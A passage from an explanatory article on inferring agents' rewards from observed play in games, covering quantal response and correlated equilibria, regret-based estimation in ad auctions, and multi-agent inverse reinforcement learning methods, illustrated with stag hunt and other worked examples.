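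For two players, the theorem covers zero-sum games, where equilibrium selection matters least because all Nash equilibria have the same value. It is more useful in larger networks, where equilibria can have different values even though the players compete. In one experiment, seven players in a chain each tried to match the next player and mismatch the previous one. Without noise, the even-numbered players ended up with different strategies in each of 100 runs. When all seven were noisy, every run reached the same outcome. When only players 1 to 3 were noisy, the strategies of players 4 and 6 still varied between runs, so an observer who relies on the theorem has to assume that every expert is noisy.

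Leonardos and Piliouras had already found in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) that if either player's noise rises far enough in a stag hunt, learning leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium from any starting point. Suppose our hunters have a noise level of 0.25 and hunt stag 97.6% of the time. If the noise rises above 0.32 for both, that equilibrium disappears and they drift towards hunting hare. They don't return to stag when the noise falls again. Enough noise does determine which equilibrium these hunters reach, but it eliminates the one that is better for both.

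### What does one noisy equilibrium reveal?

Even when there is only one QRE, this only means that the rewards determine the behaviour. An observer needs the reverse. For a player with policy $\mu$ facing an opponent with policy $\nu$, Freihaut and Ramponi take logarithms in the softmax formula and obtain

$$\sum_b\nu(b|s)R(s,a,b)=\lambda\ln\mu(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_b\nu(b|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a,b)V(s').$$

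The left side is the player's average reward for action $a$ against this opponent. $V$ is the player's value, including the bonuses, and the observer may choose any numbers for it. Every action has a positive probability, so every action gives an equation, whereas unused actions at a Nash equilibrium give only inequalities.

Their Lemma 3.6 rearranges this equation to isolate one reward:

$$R(s,a,b)=\frac{1}{\nu(b|s)}\Big[\lambda\ln\mu(a|s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\sum_{b'}\nu(b'|s)P(s'|s,a,b')V(s')-\sum_{b'\ne b}\nu(b'|s)R(s,a,b')\Big].$$

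An observer can choose $V$ freely, along with the rewards for all but one of the opponent's actions, and the formula then determines the remaining rewards. With ten states and five actions per player, each player has 250 unknown rewards, and the observer can still choose 210 numbers freely. As under Nash play, the behaviour constrains only the average reward against the observed opponent.

For the hunters at a noise level of 1, the formula leaves one equation per hunter:

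$$0.196\,[R(S,S)-R(H,S)]-0.804\,[R(H,H)-R(S,H)]=-1.41.$$

The true gains from matching the partner, 1 and 2, satisfy it. So do −1 and 1.51, which are the gains in this game:

| | Hunter 2: Stag | Hunter 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Hunter 1: Hare** | 5, 0 | 1.51, 1.51 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a noise level of 1, it and the stag hunt each have a single QRE, in which each hunter goes after stags 19.6% of the time, so no amount of observation would distinguish the two games. But if a machine that always hunts stag replaced one hunter, the other would hunt stag 73% of the time in the stag hunt and 27% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma.

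Freihaut and Ramponi repeated their simulations of the four-state game with QRE experts. They report that the inferred games had no new pure equilibria, and that the inferred rewards correlated much better with the true rewards than they did when the experts played Nash equilibria. The improvement is plausible because QRE gives an equation for every action, while Nash equilibrium gives only an inequality for some. But the highest mark on their chart of the correlations is 0.6, so the match was still only moderate. They computed each QRE by letting the players respond to each other until their policies stopped changing, which finds one equilibrium even when there are several.

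A game that explains the observed behaviour can also have equilibria that the true game lacks. In the original prisoner's dilemma, suppose confessing always gives a suspect 1 more than keeping quiet. At a noise level of 1, each suspect keeps quiet 27% of the time. The same behaviour results from a game in which each suspect gains 1 by matching a quiet partner and 1.74 by matching a confessing one. Quiet–Quiet is a Nash equilibrium in this second game but not in the true one.

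Noise does help with situations that Nash players never enter. The suspects who kept quiet because each would punish a confession left no record of the punishment, but if they sometimes confessed by accident, the recordings would eventually show the punishment too. How soon depends on the noise level. At a level of 0.25, hunters at the hare equilibrium each go after a stag about once in 3,000 days. The factor $1/\nu(b|s)$ in the reward formula, which multiplies errors in the other estimates, is then about 3,000. So rare actions may be informative only at a noise level far above the experts' own.

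### Recovering more than an average

Even the average reward is uncertain, because $V$ is free, as it was for the hunters who alternated between two valleys. Theorem 4.1 in Freihaut and Ramponi gives a condition for removing this freedom. The observer watches player 1 respond to two opponents, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, who lead to different transition probabilities, and the average rewards must be the same in both cases. Setting the two expressions for the average reward equal gives, for every state and action,

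$$V_1-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_aV_1-V_2+\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_aV_2=\lambda\,(\ln\mu_2(a|\cdot)-\ln\mu_1(a|\cdot)).$$

The unknowns are the two lists of values, $2|S|$ numbers in all. If the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S|-1$, the equations determine the average reward up to an added constant, which is harmless.

The two valleys fail this condition. They would need a rank of 3, but the hunters' actions don't affect which valley comes next. Every action therefore gives the same two rows, so the rank is at most 2. An observer has to see a hunter choose between valleys to learn how much the hunter likes a valley.

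Requiring equal average rewards is also restrictive. In the stag hunt, hunting a stag gives an average reward of 0.8 if the partner does so one time in five, and 3.6 if the partner does so nine times in ten. The theorem covers cases where changing the opponent affects where the player ends up but not its average reward for each action.

To go beyond averages, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that rewards are linearly separable:

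$$R(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b).$$

The original prisoner's dilemma has separable rewards, since a suspect gets 1 for confessing plus 3 if the other keeps quiet. Under separable rewards, one action's immediate advantage over another is the same whatever the opponent does. The stag hunt doesn't fit this form, because a hunter gains 1 by choosing Stag over Hare against a stag hunter but loses 2 against a hare hunter. Assuming separable rewards therefore rules out the dependence on the opponent's action that was hard to infer.

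Proposition 4.3 covers two observed games that share these rewards but have different transition probabilities. If the opponent has the same policy in both, the average of $R_B$ cancels, and the condition is again a rank of $2|S|-1$. Only the average reward is then identifiable up to a constant, although the proposition claims this for the reward itself. With a single opponent policy, raising $R_B$ for one of the opponent's actions and lowering it for another can leave the average unchanged, and player 1 would behave in the same way.

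If the opponent's policies differ, the observer can also separate the effects of the opponent's actions, after setting $R_B$ to zero for one opponent action in each state. The main text gives the required rank as $2|S|(|B|+1)-1$, where $|B|$ is the number of opponent actions, but this is impossible because the matrix has only $|S|(|B|+1)$ columns. The appendix gives an achievable rank of $|S|(|B|+1)-1$.

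### Using the opponent's choices as evidence

In a zero-sum game, one payoff table describes both players' interests, so both players' choices are evidence about it. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, also assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, so the observer only has to find the weights. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the softmax formula gives $m+n-2$ linear equations. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $d$.

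Suppose a soccer attacker shoots left or right and the defender covers one side. An open shot is worth $\theta_L$ on the left and $\theta_R$ on the right, and a covered shot is worth nothing. If the attacker shoots left with probability $p$ and the defender covers left with probability $q$, the equations are

$$(1-q)\theta_L-q\theta_R=\lambda\ln\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p\theta_L-(1-p)\theta_R=\lambda\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

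With true values of 2 and 1 and a noise level of 1, the attacker shoots left 52% of the time and the defender covers left 64% of the time. Putting these frequencies into the equations gives back 2 and 1. The noise adds information here, because at the Nash equilibrium both right-hand sides would be zero and the observer would learn only that a shot on the left is worth twice as much as one on the right.

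Assuming noisy players doesn't always remove the ambiguity. If both shots are equally valuable, both players choose each side half the time, whether a goal is worth 1 or 100. The two equations then give the same information, so the observer learns that the values are equal but not what they are. When the rank condition fails like this, Liao and colleagues keep every set of weights that fits the data and stays below a chosen size. Their estimate of this collection approaches the correct one as data accumulate.

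Identification depends largely on the features. Adding the same amount to every payoff never changes anybody's behaviour, so the rank condition can hold only if the features rule out such a shift. The soccer example ruled it out by fixing the payoff of a covered shot at zero. A completely unknown table of $m\times n$ payoffs always has too many unknowns for one equilibrium to determine, even if we ignore constant shifts.

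Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. They apply the same equations to the long-run value of each joint action, combining the evidence from all states. They then subtract the discounted value of what follows from this long-run value to get the reward at each step. The reward at a step is therefore unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and at every later one.

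### When the noise level is unknown

These methods assume that the observer knows the noise level $\lambda$. The softmax formula depends only on payoffs divided by $\lambda$, so doubling the payoffs and $\lambda$ together leaves behaviour unchanged. A careful player with little at stake therefore looks the same as a careless player with a lot at stake. In the soccer example, an observer who doesn't know $\lambda$ again learns only the two-to-one ratio.

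Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, propose fixing the scale of the rewards instead. They use the same kind of zero-sum game with known features and assume that the weight vector has a known norm, such as 1. They first estimate the weights divided by the noise level, then choose the noise level that gives the weight vector the correct norm. This determines both the weights and the noise level, provided that the rank condition holds and the players don't choose all their actions equally often.

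They compared this with Liao and colleagues' method on random games with ten actions per player, 10,000 observations per game and a true noise level of 2.

| Method | Noise level used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | Estimated | 0.124 |
| Liao and colleagues | 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Liao and colleagues | 1 | 0.503 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4 | 1.045 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true noise level makes the weights half as long as they should be, an error of 0.5, and assuming double makes them twice as long, an error of 1. The new method avoided these errors because it was given the true length of the weights instead of the noise level. When Virk and colleagues gave it the wrong length, its estimate of the noise level was wrong in proportion, but the relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate.

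Relative reward sizes are enough to predict how the same players would respond to a new opponent, provided their noise level doesn't change. But an observer who has to combine the rewards with a quantity measured in other units also needs to know their scale. For example, the observer needs the scale of the delivery cart's rewards to predict whether a charge of 5 would drive it from its dock.

### Players who answer each other's actions

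Payoff tables and lists of states become unmanageable in large games. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Yu, Song and Ermon, introduced MA-AIRL for such cases. It builds on maximum-entropy IRL, which finds the rewards that make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible. Nash equilibrium is a poor fit for this approach because it gives inferior actions zero probability, so a single mistake in the recordings would rule out the true rewards. QRE allows mistakes but defines the players' policies only as the solution to a set of equations, which makes the probability of a recording hard to calculate.

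Yu, Song and Ermon therefore define a new equilibrium, the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, players take turns revising their planned actions. Each uses the softmax rule, but responds to the others' current plans instead of their average behaviour. Over many rounds, the probability of each combination of actions converges. These long-run probabilities are the equilibrium, and they are unique for any game and any positive noise level.

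In the stag hunt with a noise level of 1, both players hunt stag 22% of the time, both hunt hare 61% of the time, and they mismatch the other 17%. At a noise level of 0.25, both hunt hare 98% of the time. The model gives a unique prediction, but it assumes that players keep moving between all the possible outcomes, so it cannot describe two groups with the same payoffs where one always hunts stag and the other always hunts hare. As the noise falls, it predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium for both groups.

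The model also changes what the observer infers. MA-AIRL fits the probability of each player's action given what the others did, a shortcut called pseudolikelihood. If hunters revise their plans in turn, then at a noise level of 1 they hunt stag 73% of the time when the partner does and 12% when the partner hunts hare. An observer can recover both gains from matching from these two frequencies. But hunters in an ordinary QRE choose independently, so they hunt stag 20% of the time in both cases. An observer using pseudolikelihood would conclude that hare is better by 1.41 whatever the partner does, and would miss that stag is better when the partner hunts stag.

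Yu, Song and Ermon report that, in simulated tasks that mixed cooperation and competition, MA-AIRL recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones and imitated experts much better than earlier methods. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from MA-AIRL in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*. Their method, MAMQL, estimates each action's value to a player, averaged over the other players' actions, and assumes that the player chooses actions by applying softmax to these averages. This turns each player's task into single-agent inference, much like Fu and colleagues' method of solving one player at a time.

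Haynam and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks. In Gems, two agents collected gems of their own colour or cooperated to collect more valuable purple ones. In Overcooked, two cooks made soup together. In the third task, four cars crossed an intersection. The table gives average returns, which for Gems are those of one agent.

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
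| Experts | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL came close to the experts in two tasks and achieved about half their return in Overcooked. It needed 4,000 to 13,000 training episodes, compared with 100,000 for MA-AIRL. Its inferred rewards were 3 to 300 times closer to the true rewards than those of the other methods.

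However, like Lemma 3.6, MAMQL constrains only the average reward over the other players' actions. It then fits a full reward function to these averages, using a penalty to help choose among the many functions that fit. Haynam and colleagues measured the reward error on trajectories from training, so the results don't show how accurate the rewards would be if the other agents changed their behaviour.

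### Could noise explain anything?

All the experts in those tests were computer programs, and Haynam and colleagues warn that people may have biases that softmax can't describe. An observer could allow for such biases by making the noise more flexible. But in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed that if researchers may freely choose the distribution of the players' errors, QRE can explain any behaviour in any normal-form game, even when the payoffs are known.

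Suppose a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma keeps quiet 90% of the time, although confessing always gives a payoff 1 higher. Errors that average zero can explain this behaviour if the suspect overestimates the payoff of keeping quiet by 2 in 90% of plays and underestimates it by 18 in the rest. A model that allows any errors averaging zero can fit any behaviour, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

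Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey had already responded to an earlier version of this argument in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2005). They restrict how players respond instead of specifying their errors. Every action must have a positive probability, the probabilities must change smoothly with the payoffs, an action must become more likely when its own payoff rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. Under these conditions the suspect must keep quiet less than half the time, so a suspect who kept quiet 90% of the time would refute the model. Softmax meets all four conditions, and with a known noise level it predicts exactly how often the suspect keeps quiet.

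This reply works for experimenters, who set the payoffs themselves. In IRL the payoffs are unknown, so an observer who sees the suspect keep quiet 90% of the time will infer that keeping quiet has the higher payoff. Lemma 3.6 shows the same problem for softmax, since any pair of policies that gives every action some probability is an equilibrium under some rewards. One observed equilibrium therefore can't refute the model unless the observer already knows something about the rewards.

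Under the conditions of Goeree and colleagues, an observer can still infer that an action the player chooses more often is better on average against the observed opponents. How much better depends on the shape of the noise. Suppose a player chooses one action over its alternative 90% of the time in one situation and 99% of the time in another. Under softmax, the action's advantage is 2.1 times as large in the second situation. If the player's errors follow a normal distribution instead, it is 1.8 times as large. An observer would need to see play under the same rewards in several different games to find out which noise model is right.

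## What if the observed agents are coordinated by a signal, or still learning?

In a QRE, as in a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently and have stopped changing their policies. Drivers at a traffic light break the first assumption, because they all respond to the same light. Advertisers who revise their bids several times an hour may break the second. Both situations can be modelled with weaker assumptions, which change what an observer can infer.

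### A signal for the hunters

Suppose the two hunters look at the sky each morning, and both hunt stag if it is clear and hare if it is cloudy. Neither gains by ignoring the sky, because each does best by matching the other. If half the days are clear, each earns 3 on average. They never mismatch, whereas hunters who randomised independently sometimes would.

Robert Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions from a joint distribution $p$ and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying:

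$$\sum_{a^{-i}}p(a^i,a^{-i})\left[R^i(a^i,a^{-i})-R^i(b^i,a^{-i})\right]\ge0$$

for every player $i$, recommended action $a^i$ and alternative $b^i$. The weather, a traffic light or a shared history can do the mediator's job. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

In the stag hunt, let $p_{SH}$ be the probability that hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, and similarly for the other combinations. When hunter 1 receives the recommendation Stag, obeying gains 1 if hunter 2 hunts stag and loses 2 if hunter 2 hunts hare. Working through the other cases gives four conditions:

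$$p_{SS}\ge2p_{SH},\quad p_{SS}\ge2p_{HS},\quad 2p_{HH}\ge p_{SH},\quad 2p_{HH}\ge p_{HS}.$$

These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so the set of correlated equilibria is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also one. Linear programming can quickly find a correlated equilibrium, even one with the highest total payoff, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

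Correlated equilibrium still leaves the problem of multiple equilibria, and in one sense makes it worse. The stag hunt has three Nash equilibria but infinitely many correlated ones. Depending on how often the sky is clear, the hunters can earn any average payoff from 2 to 4. Someone who re-solves an inferred game therefore has more equilibria to choose from.

The assumption also rests on different conditions about what the players know. Aumann (1987) showed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that the outcome is a correlated equilibrium if it is common knowledge that the players maximise expected utility, and if their beliefs differ only because they have different information. Unlike in Aumann and Brandenburger's two-player result for Nash equilibrium, the players need a common prior but don't need to know each other's conjectures.

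### What obedience reveals

For a known $p$, the inequality above is also linear in the rewards. If the players act independently, it reduces to the Nash condition, so the feasible reward set is the same. An observer who isn't sure whether a signal exists therefore loses nothing at this stage by making the weaker assumption.

If a signal does exist, the observer can learn more than from a single pure equilibrium. The hunters who watch the sky obey it on both kinds of day, which requires

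$$R(S,S)\ge R(H,S)\quad\text{and}\quad R(H,H)\ge R(S,H).$$

The signal changes what the partner does, so the observer sees each hunter respond to both of the partner's actions. Observing Hare–Hare alone gave only the second condition. The first condition rules out the prisoner's dilemma. The observer still doesn't know how much the hunters value a shared stag, since a payoff of 100 would also satisfy both conditions.

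To use this, the observer has to record the hunters' actions jointly. The same two conditions then hold for recordings pooled from pairs of hunters that have settled on different Nash equilibria, because a mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium.

### Predicting play before choosing a reward

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) developed a method that predicts behaviour without first identifying which feasible reward is the true one.

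1. Describe payoffs by known features. If $\theta^i_a$ lists the features of outcome $a$ for player $i$, the payoff is $w\cdot\theta^i_a$, where the weights $w$ are unknown. For drivers going home, the features might be travel time, distance, fuel and time spent stationary.
2. For each possible switch, such as "take the bridge whenever the signal recommends the tunnel", work out the player's expected gain. The largest gain over all players and switches is the regret $R(\sigma,w)$ of the joint behaviour $\sigma$. It is zero exactly when $\sigma$ is a correlated equilibrium.
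3. Require the predicted behaviour $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed behaviour $\tilde\sigma$, whatever the weights are:

$$R(\hat\sigma,w)\le R(\tilde\sigma,w)\quad\text{for every } w.$$

4. Among all the predictions that meet this requirement, choose the most random one.

The requirement in step 3 is called strong rationality. It covers every $w$ because the observer doesn't know the true weights. If a prediction had more regret than the observed behaviour under some weights, those might be the true ones, and the players would then prefer what they actually did to the prediction. The requirement also ensures that if the players were within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium under their true weights, so is the prediction. Fu and colleagues' theorem for payoff tables establishes a version of strong rationality for players who act independently.

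Linear programming duality reduces the check over infinitely many weights to a finite one. Each switch produces a list of changes in the expected features. Strong rationality holds exactly when every such list under the prediction is a weighted average of the lists under the observed behaviour. These constraints are linear in $\hat\sigma$.

Many distributions usually satisfy them, so step 4 needs a rule. Waugh and colleagues choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which has the smallest worst-case prediction error of all strongly rational predictions. It takes the form

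$$\hat\sigma(a)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_f r_f(a)\cdot\lambda_f\Big),$$

where $r_f(a)$ is the list of feature changes from switch $f$ at outcome $a$, and the algorithm finds the weights $\lambda_f$. Outcomes that a player would strongly regret get a low probability.

In the stag hunt, the prediction depends heavily on the features. If the only feature is the hunter's true payoff, the maximum-entropy prediction is that both hunt stag 37% of the time, both hunt hare 26% and they mismatch 37%. This prediction is the same whether the observed hunters always hunt stag, always hunt hare or follow the sky. All three behaviours have zero regret, so strong rationality doesn't distinguish between them. If each of a hunter's four possible payoffs has its own feature, the method reproduces the observed behaviour exactly in all three cases.

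Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in a longer paper with the same title, acknowledge that strong rationality treats players as indifferent between correlated equilibria. They offer an extra constraint that requires each player's average payoff to match the observations. With the single payoff feature, this constraint restores the right prediction for hunters who always hunt stag or always hunt hare. For hunters who follow the sky, when clear and cloudy days are equally common, the method would still predict a mismatch 26% of the time.

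The 2013 paper also describes a stricter requirement called regret matching, under which every switch has the same regret in the prediction as in the observations. (A well-known learning rule has the same name but is something else.)

### Drivers, market entry and hotels

In the 2011 experiment, seven simulated drivers each chose one of four routes home, which gives $4^7=16{,}384$ possible outcomes. The drivers' payoffs depended mainly on travel time and slightly on fuel. They followed an approximate correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Waugh and colleagues scored predictions by log-loss, the average negative log of the probability assigned to the outcomes that occurred, so lower is better.

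Their method came close to its best performance after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred eventually did better, but only after about 10,000 observations. The method could not have matched the true behaviour exactly, because the drivers maximised their total payoff, which strong rationality excludes. When observations were scarce, the method also beat single-agent maximum-entropy IRL applied to each driver separately.

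The researchers then changed the game and predicted the drivers' behaviour in the new one. Counting outcomes from the original game doesn't help with this, so they compared their predictions with those of a logistic model that uses the payoff features but not regret.

| Change | Logistic model | Waugh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New road | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
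| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

Guessing uniformly would score about 6.8 and predicting with the true distribution about 2.7, so the method closed most of the gap in every case. The simulation suited the method, however, because the simulated drivers were near a correlated equilibrium and the features determined their payoffs.

The 2013 paper tested its method on real decisions. In one data set, groups of four students decided fifty times whether to enter a market that became less profitable as more of them entered. With the expected payoff as the only feature, the method predicted their choices better than logistic regression did. When both methods could also use the history of play, the method's advantage shrank, and logistic regression did better on small samples.

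The other data set recorded when six hotel chains opened or closed hotels in forty Texas counties over fifteen years. Compared with a model that used no features, logistic regression reduced log-loss by 2.6%, single-agent IRL by 4.3% and the inverse equilibrium method by 6.3%. All three were equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, and the inverse equilibrium method helped only in predicting which one would, as one would expect. The gain is modest, and nobody knows the chains' true payoffs, so the result can't show that the method found them.

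### When the payoff table is too large to write down

With twenty drivers and four routes, the payoff table has more than a trillion outcomes, but most games of this size have a compact description. For example, if a driver's delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, the delays on ten roads can be described with 200 numbers, one for each road and each possible number of users.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, show how to infer these numbers from a correlated equilibrium without ever writing out the full table. The equilibrium condition has the form

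$$p^{\top}C\,O\,v\ge0,$$

where $v$ lists the unknown numbers, $O$ converts them into payoffs for every outcome, and $C$ compares obeying a recommendation with disobeying it. $C$ and $O$ are exponentially large, but the product $p^{\top}CO$ has only as many entries as $v$. To compute it for the drivers, the observer needs the probability that a given number of the others use each road, which takes a short calculation, adding one driver at a time. This works as long as $p$ itself has a compact description, as a mixture of a manageable number of independent distributions. Linear programming then finds suitable payoffs in polynomial time. The result covers congestion games, scheduling games, games on networks and several other families, and it covers Nash equilibria too, because they are a special case.

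The observer does need to know the structure of the game. Suppose a player's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network, and the observer has several candidate networks for each of several games. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that it is NP-hard to choose a network for each game and find payoffs that fit all the games and aren't trivially constant.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in which variables must be set to true or false so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. Each clause becomes a game with three candidate networks, and choosing a network means choosing which term is true. If a player had to be "true" in one game and "false" in another, its preferences would contradict each other. Inferring preferences is easy when the right networks are given, so the large reduction in computation depends on knowing who affects whom. Someone observing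 hunters or drivers may know this, but someone observing rival traders may not.

### Learners need not settle

One defence of the Nash assumption given in earlier sections, that players can reach an equilibrium by trial and error, is weaker than it looks.

Suppose the soccer attacker, who wants to go where the defender isn't, and the defender both gradually shift towards whichever side is currently working better for them. If the defender favours the left, the attacker drifts right. The defender follows, and the attacker drifts back to the left. With very small steps, their probabilities circle the equilibrium for ever without getting any closer. An observer who averaged over complete circles would see each player choose each side half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but at most moments at least one player would be favouring one side.

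In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell called a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and on what everyone is doing, but not on the others' payoffs. They proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule based only on current play leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have just one. They later found that some uncoupled rules with memory and randomness do. Still, real players rarely know each other's payoffs, so an observer can't assume that sensible learners will reach a Nash equilibrium.

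Simple learners can guarantee something weaker. A player has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ if its average payoff over $T$ rounds is within $\varepsilon$ of what the best single action would have earned in hindsight:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R^i(a^i_t,a^{-i}_t)\ge\max_{b^i}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R^i(b^i,a^{-i}_t)-\varepsilon.$$

Many algorithms push this regret towards zero whatever the other players do. When it is low for all players, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse* correlated equilibria, in which players must decide whether to obey the mediator before hearing its recommendation. If the players also have low regret for every switch from one action to another, the frequencies approach the set of correlated equilibria. The two sets are the same when each player has two actions, as in the stag hunt.

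The frequencies approach a set and may keep moving inside it, so an analyst cannot predict a particular outcome from low regret. The analyst also cannot always identify the best outcome, because finding a coarse correlated equilibrium with a high total payoff can be intractable in large games with compact descriptions, according to *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015).

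### Inferring rewards from low regret

An observer can use the regret inequality to look for rewards under which the recorded play has little regret. The observer need not assume that the agents have reached an equilibrium or follow a particular learning rule, but must choose how much regret to allow.

Suppose hunter 2 hunts stag on each of 100 days. Hunter 1 hunts hare for the first 30 days, realises that stag is better, and hunts stag for the other 70. Let $g$ be hunter 1's gain from matching a stag-hunting partner, which is really 1. Compared with always hunting stag, hunter 1 has lost $0.3g$ a day. Compared with always hunting hare, it has gained $0.7g$. If its regret is at most $\varepsilon$, then

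$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{0.7}\le g\le\frac{\varepsilon}{0.3}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$, only $g=0$ is possible, so an observer who assumed no regret would conclude that hunter 1 is indifferent. The true value becomes possible only when $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.3, and by then $g$ could also be as low as −0.43. The inequality does not depend on the order of the days, so reversing the 100 days would give the same bounds, even though an observer could see from the record that hunter 1 moved from hare to stag and stayed there.

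### What is a click worth?

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, applied the idea to advertising auctions on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For each search, advertisers bid an amount per click for positions on the results page, and an advertiser pays only if the searcher clicks its ad. The observer knows the bids and the auction rules and wants to infer $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser.

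Because $v$ is a single number, every alternative bid gives a simple bound on it. Let $\Delta P$ be the average number of extra clicks that a fixed bid $b'$ would have won, and $\Delta C$ the extra cost. Low regret requires

$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le\Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every fixed bid } b'.$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks in a week for \$20 more. If the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most \$1. If a lower bid would have lost 10 clicks and saved \$7, a click is worth at least \$0.70. Allowing \$2 of regret over the week widens the range from \$0.70–\$1.00 to \$0.50–\$1.10. Sometimes the bounds contradict each other when the allowed regret $\varepsilon$ is zero, and some value fits only if $\varepsilon$ is larger.

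Under mild smoothness conditions, the error with the weaker assumption shrinks almost as fast, as the number of sampled auctions $N$ grows, as it does for an earlier method that assumed a Nash equilibrium. The error bound is larger by a factor of $(\log N)^{1/3}$, which is about 2.4 for a million auctions.

Nekipelov and colleagues studied nine advertisers' accounts from one industry over a week. The advertisers changed their bids up to several times an hour, so they were probably using algorithms. Each account held many listings, which pair an advertisement with a search term. For each listing, the researchers found the value of a click that minimized regret as a share of the payoff from the best fixed bid.

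In a typical account, almost 30% of listings had practically no regret or even negative regret, which is possible because a bidder who adapts can beat every fixed bid. For the other 70%, the smallest possible regret was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred value of a click.

The researchers interpret the listings with higher regret as still learning. This is plausible for some of them. In one example, a listing with a rising bid had higher regret than a more stable listing. But regret of 40% is not low, and it could have other causes, such as clicks becoming more valuable during the week or an advertiser wanting something besides clicks. Choosing the value with the least regret also makes every bidder look as competent as possible, even one who made mistakes for half the week.

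*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses the simplest version of this rule, which tries every value from 1 to 60 and keeps the one with the least regret.

Nobody knows the Bing advertisers' true values, but an observer can check predictions of their later bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, did this by estimating each bidder's payoffs and learning rule together from Bing data. Their methods predicted bids better than methods that assume bidders always respond optimally to the competition. The predictions improved again when the model allowed bidders to care about visibility as well as clicks. So some apparent regret may come from leaving out part of what the bidder wants.

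### Watching a learner improve

The regret inequality ignores the order of events, which can be the most informative part of the record. Alexis Jacq, Matthieu Geist, Ana Paiva and Olivier Pietquin studied this for a single agent in *Learning from a Learner* (2019). The observer sees a series of improving policies and assumes that at each step the agent shifts towards actions with higher long-run value, according to a softmax rule. The observer can then infer from the size of each shift how much better one action is than another.

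The delivery cart from the first section shows how an agent's mistakes while learning can reveal the size of a reward difference. Once fully trained, the cart always goes to the dock, so the observer learns only that the dock is at least as good as the yard. But if the observer sees the cart choose at random and then, after one improvement with a noise level of 1, choose the dock 73% of the time, the long-run advantage of going to the dock must be $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, the reward at the dock is therefore about 1.1 higher than at the yard. This calculation depends on the observer having the right learning rule and noise level.

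When several agents learn at once, each one's situation keeps changing as the others learn. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) deals with this by modelling how every agent reacts to what the others have just done. The aim is to recover, from the agents' actions alone, a shared rule that sets each agent's payoff based on what they all do, such as a platform's secret formula for paying its workers.

1. Start with a trial payoff rule, usually a neural network.
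2. After each round, use it to work out what each agent would have earned from each of its actions, given what the others actually did.
3. Update each agent's score for every action, by averaging the old score with this new payoff.
4. Apply softmax to the scores, with some random exploration, to predict each agent's next action.
5. Adjust the payoff rule to make the recorded actions more probable, and repeat.

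Suppose a hunter starts with equal scores for stag and hare, gives the latest payoff a weight of one half, and has a noise level of 1. If the partner hunts hare, the hunter's score for hare rises by 1 more than its score for stag, so it hunts hare the next day with probability 73%. If the partner hunts stag, the score for stag rises by 0.5 more, and the hunter hunts stag the next day with probability 62%. By comparing what hunters do after each kind of day, the observer can recover both gains from matching the partner, 2 for hare and 1 for stag. A single Nash equilibrium or QRE gives at most one equation linking the two gains.

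An and Du prove a result of this kind for a simpler model in which each agent responds by softmax to the others' current actions. For any combination of the others' actions, the observer can identify the differences between the payoffs of an agent's own actions. As in a QRE, the observer can't identify amounts that depend only on the others' actions, or the scale of the payoffs if the noise level is unknown.

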